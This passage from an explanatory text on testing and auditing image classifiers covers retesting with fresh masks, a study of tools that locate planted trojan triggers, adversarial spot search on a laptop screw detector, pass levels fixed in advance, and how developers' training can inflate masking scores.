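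A retrained network needs to be tested with new masks because it can learn to recognize the ones used in training. Suppose the debugger covers the lettering on buses with grey rectangles in the training photographs. The network might learn that a grey rectangle on the side of a vehicle means "bus". It would then pass a second test with grey rectangles but fail on a bus that never had lettering. Testing it on masks with a different fill and outline, and on unedited photographs of buses without lettering, would expose the mistake.

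If the retest fails, the debugger should repeat step 1 on the retrained network. If the company name no longer has an effect, the repair worked but another false cue has replaced the name. If the name still has its old effect, the added photographs didn't change what the network learned. A full search for sufficient subsets is more informative here than retesting the old suspicion, since the new cue may be somewhere the debugger didn't think to look.

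#### Do the tools locate planted faults?

Debuggers often first suspect a fault from a map of important pixels. To test how far to trust such maps, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults whose causes they knew. These faults were trojans, associations deliberately trained into a network so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley emoji into a few training pictures and labelled those pictures "bullfrog". The trained network then classified 95.8% of validation pictures with the emoji as "bullfrog".

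They tested 16 tools that score pixels on 100 pictures with such a trigger, using two networks, a ResNet50 and a VGG19. They then calculated how well each tool's map of scores correlated with the trigger's true location. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the network. Only occlusion, the sliding-square method of Zeiler and Fergus, beat the edge detector consistently. Five other tools, including LIME, beat it slightly on average.

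Occlusion suited this task because the trigger was one compact patch of 64 by 64 pixels, and covering it removes the cause of the error. This success doesn't make occlusion the best tool in general, since it did poorly in the insertion tests on ordinary photographs. Casper and colleagues note that it has trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features. The two cues on the invented bus would be such a set.

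The tools also had an advantage that debuggers often lack, because every test picture contained the trigger. If none of a debugger's photographs has a smiley emoji in it, masking can't reveal what the emoji does. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that use the network itself to generate pictures of possible triggers. People looked at these pictures and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. They chose correctly 47% of the time with the best single method and 49% with all nine together, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method reliably revealed triggers that change the style of the whole picture.

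These results may even be too favourable. Networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so Casper and colleagues suspect ordinary faults are harder to find. A debugger should use a map to generate hypotheses and the masking test to confirm them.

#### The smallest change that breaks a screw detector

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) looked for worst cases in a working industrial system. The Danish Technological Institute is developing a robot that takes old laptops apart and uses a detector to find the screws. If the detector mistakes an empty hole for a screw, the robot may damage the laptop or need help from a person.

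Their tool, PROBE, adds a soft-edged coloured spot near the objects in a picture. The spot only tints the pixels under it, by at most 48 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so most of the information survives. PROBE adjusts the spot's position, size, softness and colour to lower three quantities at once:

- the detector's confidence in its correct detections
- the overlap between the detected boxes and the true ones
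- the size of the change, calculated as the share of pixels affected times their tint as a fraction of the maximum

No single spot is best on all three, because a stronger tint does more damage but counts as a larger change. PROBE therefore keeps 40 spots with different compromises. It improves them over 500 rounds, which takes 20,000 runs of the detector per picture, and Isaku and colleagues compared the result with the same number of random spots:

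| Detector trained on | Spots that cause an error, PROBE | Spots that cause an error, random |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and similar objects | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Also screws in fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

PROBE's harmful spots were also smaller or fainter on average. The percentages compare the two searches and don't predict how often the robot will fail, since stray light isn't optimised against the detector. Almost all the pictures in this comparison came from the detectors' training data. On 25 pictures from outside it, PROBE's rates were higher, at 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%.

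The two simpler detectors mostly confused one kind of object with another, while the third more often drew the box in the wrong place, which suggests that they need different repairs. Even spots that caused no error could make the answers less stable. For the simplest detector, 17.8% of these spots changed the confidence by more than 0.05.

Isaku and colleagues recommend adding the failures to the training data and reusing old spots to test new versions of a detector. But a debugger who retested a repaired system only with old spots could wrongly conclude that it was almost faultless. In the team's tests, spots that PROBE had designed for the simplest detector caused errors in only 0.8% of cases on the third one, while a new search against the third detector raised the rate to 15.2%. The team hasn't yet reported whether retraining on the failures improves a detector.

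### Pass levels fixed in advance

To say whether a claim holds, an auditor needs a pass level chosen before the test. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define a robustness claim as a statement that a named system will keep up a stated behaviour under stated conditions, judged by a stated criterion. "The classifier is robust to masking" leaves out most of this. An auditor could check this claim instead: "Version 3 labels at least 90% of bus photographs correctly when random patches hide up to 30% of the bus, with each of four fills."

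The auditor should also decide how to account for chance. Suppose the classifier is right on 186 of 200 photographs, or 93%. The 95% interval runs from about 89.5% to 96.5%, so the test doesn't establish that its accuracy is at least 90%. The same accuracy on 1,000 photographs would, because the lower end of the interval would be about 91.4%. If the developer and auditor haven't agreed whether the estimate or the lower end must reach 90%, they can disagree about whether the classifier passed the smaller test.

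*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) attaches each requirement for a driving system to a list of camera conditions. In its example, a detector must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, under every listed condition, including lens scratches, obstructions, low light and a misplaced sensor. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about detection distances at stated fog densities have a similar form.

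The proposal is a position paper without test results, and it leaves two difficulties. First, Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the conditions into five groups with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 feasible combinations, which multiply to more than 80 million, and they leave choosing the most critical ones to future work. Second, they classify an obstruction as "low" or "high", and two testers could draw that line in different places. A masking test can help because it expresses an obstruction as a share of the picture or of the pedestrian.

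#### Levels set from human tolerance

The 30% figure in the bus claim still needs a justification. Hu and colleagues proposed in 2022 to base pass levels on human tolerance, so that a system should handle any change that people can handle. An auditor could show people photographs of buses with more and more of the bus masked. Suppose people correctly identify 96% of the buses with nothing masked, 95% with 30% masked and 80% with 40% masked. Their tolerance ends somewhere between 30% and 40% masking, so the system should maintain its own accuracy until at least 30% of the bus is masked.

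The method lets the auditor justify the number without relying on the developer's results, and keeps the auditor from blaming a system for missing a bus that nobody could recognise. The auditor needs to add masking in small steps near the limit, since Ullman and colleagues found that human recognition can collapse after a slight reduction in the image. The viewing time also has to suit the task, because people who study a picture for ten seconds will tolerate more masking than drivers who glance at a road.

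Human tolerance of masking can still be the wrong standard. Drivers fail in dense fog too, so a car that matches them there may not be safe enough. A system can also match human accuracy at every level of masking by using different evidence, such as the company name on a bus, so the auditor has to test separately whether the evidence is relevant.

#### What an audit requires

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish an audit from a test. A test produces observations, such as accuracy under a certain mask. In an audit, the auditor judges whether those observations, together with logs, documents and monitoring data, are enough to support the claim being made, and states the limits of that judgement. Evidence about one kind of damage doesn't apply to another, so a good masking result can't support a claim about how the system performs in fog.

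Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, drew up 43 requirements for how audits of robustness should work, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers. The survey shows that practitioners find the list sensible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tried the requirements in real audits yet, so we don't know whether following them helps audits catch more faults.

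The auditor's access determines which of the four questions they can answer. An auditor who can see only the system's outputs can measure survival, mask the object or the background, and search for bad masks. They need the network's activations to run restoration tests inside it, and the company's records to find out which masks the developer used in training. An audit is also effectively out of date once the developer updates the model or the surroundings change.

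European law makes some of this compulsory without setting a pass level. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The level therefore has to be justified case by case. Providers who breach their obligations risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

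### Training to the test

Once a pass level is public, developers have a reason to train for it. Training on masked pictures reliably raises masking scores. *MixPro* (2023) describes a training method that uses masks to mix pictures. DeiT-S trained this way was more accurate than the ordinary version at every level of Naseer and colleagues' test. Training can also raise certified accuracy, which is the aim of *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023).

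Some of this improvement is real. A network that has met grey squares in training no longer mistakes them for a crossword puzzle, and input dropout helped a classifier on corrupted photographs that it hadn't trained on. But masked training can also strengthen a false cue. Suppose a polar bear fills nine of 49 patches, and the developer masks a random 39 patches in each training picture. The mask hides the whole bear with probability

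C(39, 9) / C(49, 9) = 10.3%

About one in ten training pictures is labeled "polar bear" but shows no visible bear. The network can reduce its error on these pictures only by learning to predict "polar bear" from snow. Its score on heavily masked test pictures then rises, because those pictures have the same snow.

An auditor can separate the two effects by including pictures on which a good system should change its answer. Suppose a developer trains two new versions of a classifier:

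| Test | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% masked: correct | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Only the bear masked: still "polar bear" | 50% | 85% | 10% |
| Polar bear on grass: correct | 60% | 45% | 80% |

In these invented figures, versions A and B score the same on the usual masking test. Version A has learned to rely on the snow, while version B needs the bear and recognises it in new surroundings. For the middle test, the mask's outline should not resemble a bear.

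The auditor can also ask for the masks and fills that the developer used in training, then test with others. Naseer and colleagues did something similar when they shifted their masks out of line with the transformers' patches. Most models gave similar results, but the accuracy of ViT-L, a much larger transformer, dropped significantly. A large gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar masks suggests that the network learned to handle particular masks. The auditor should keep the new masks and photographs private, because a developer who receives them can train on them before the next audit.
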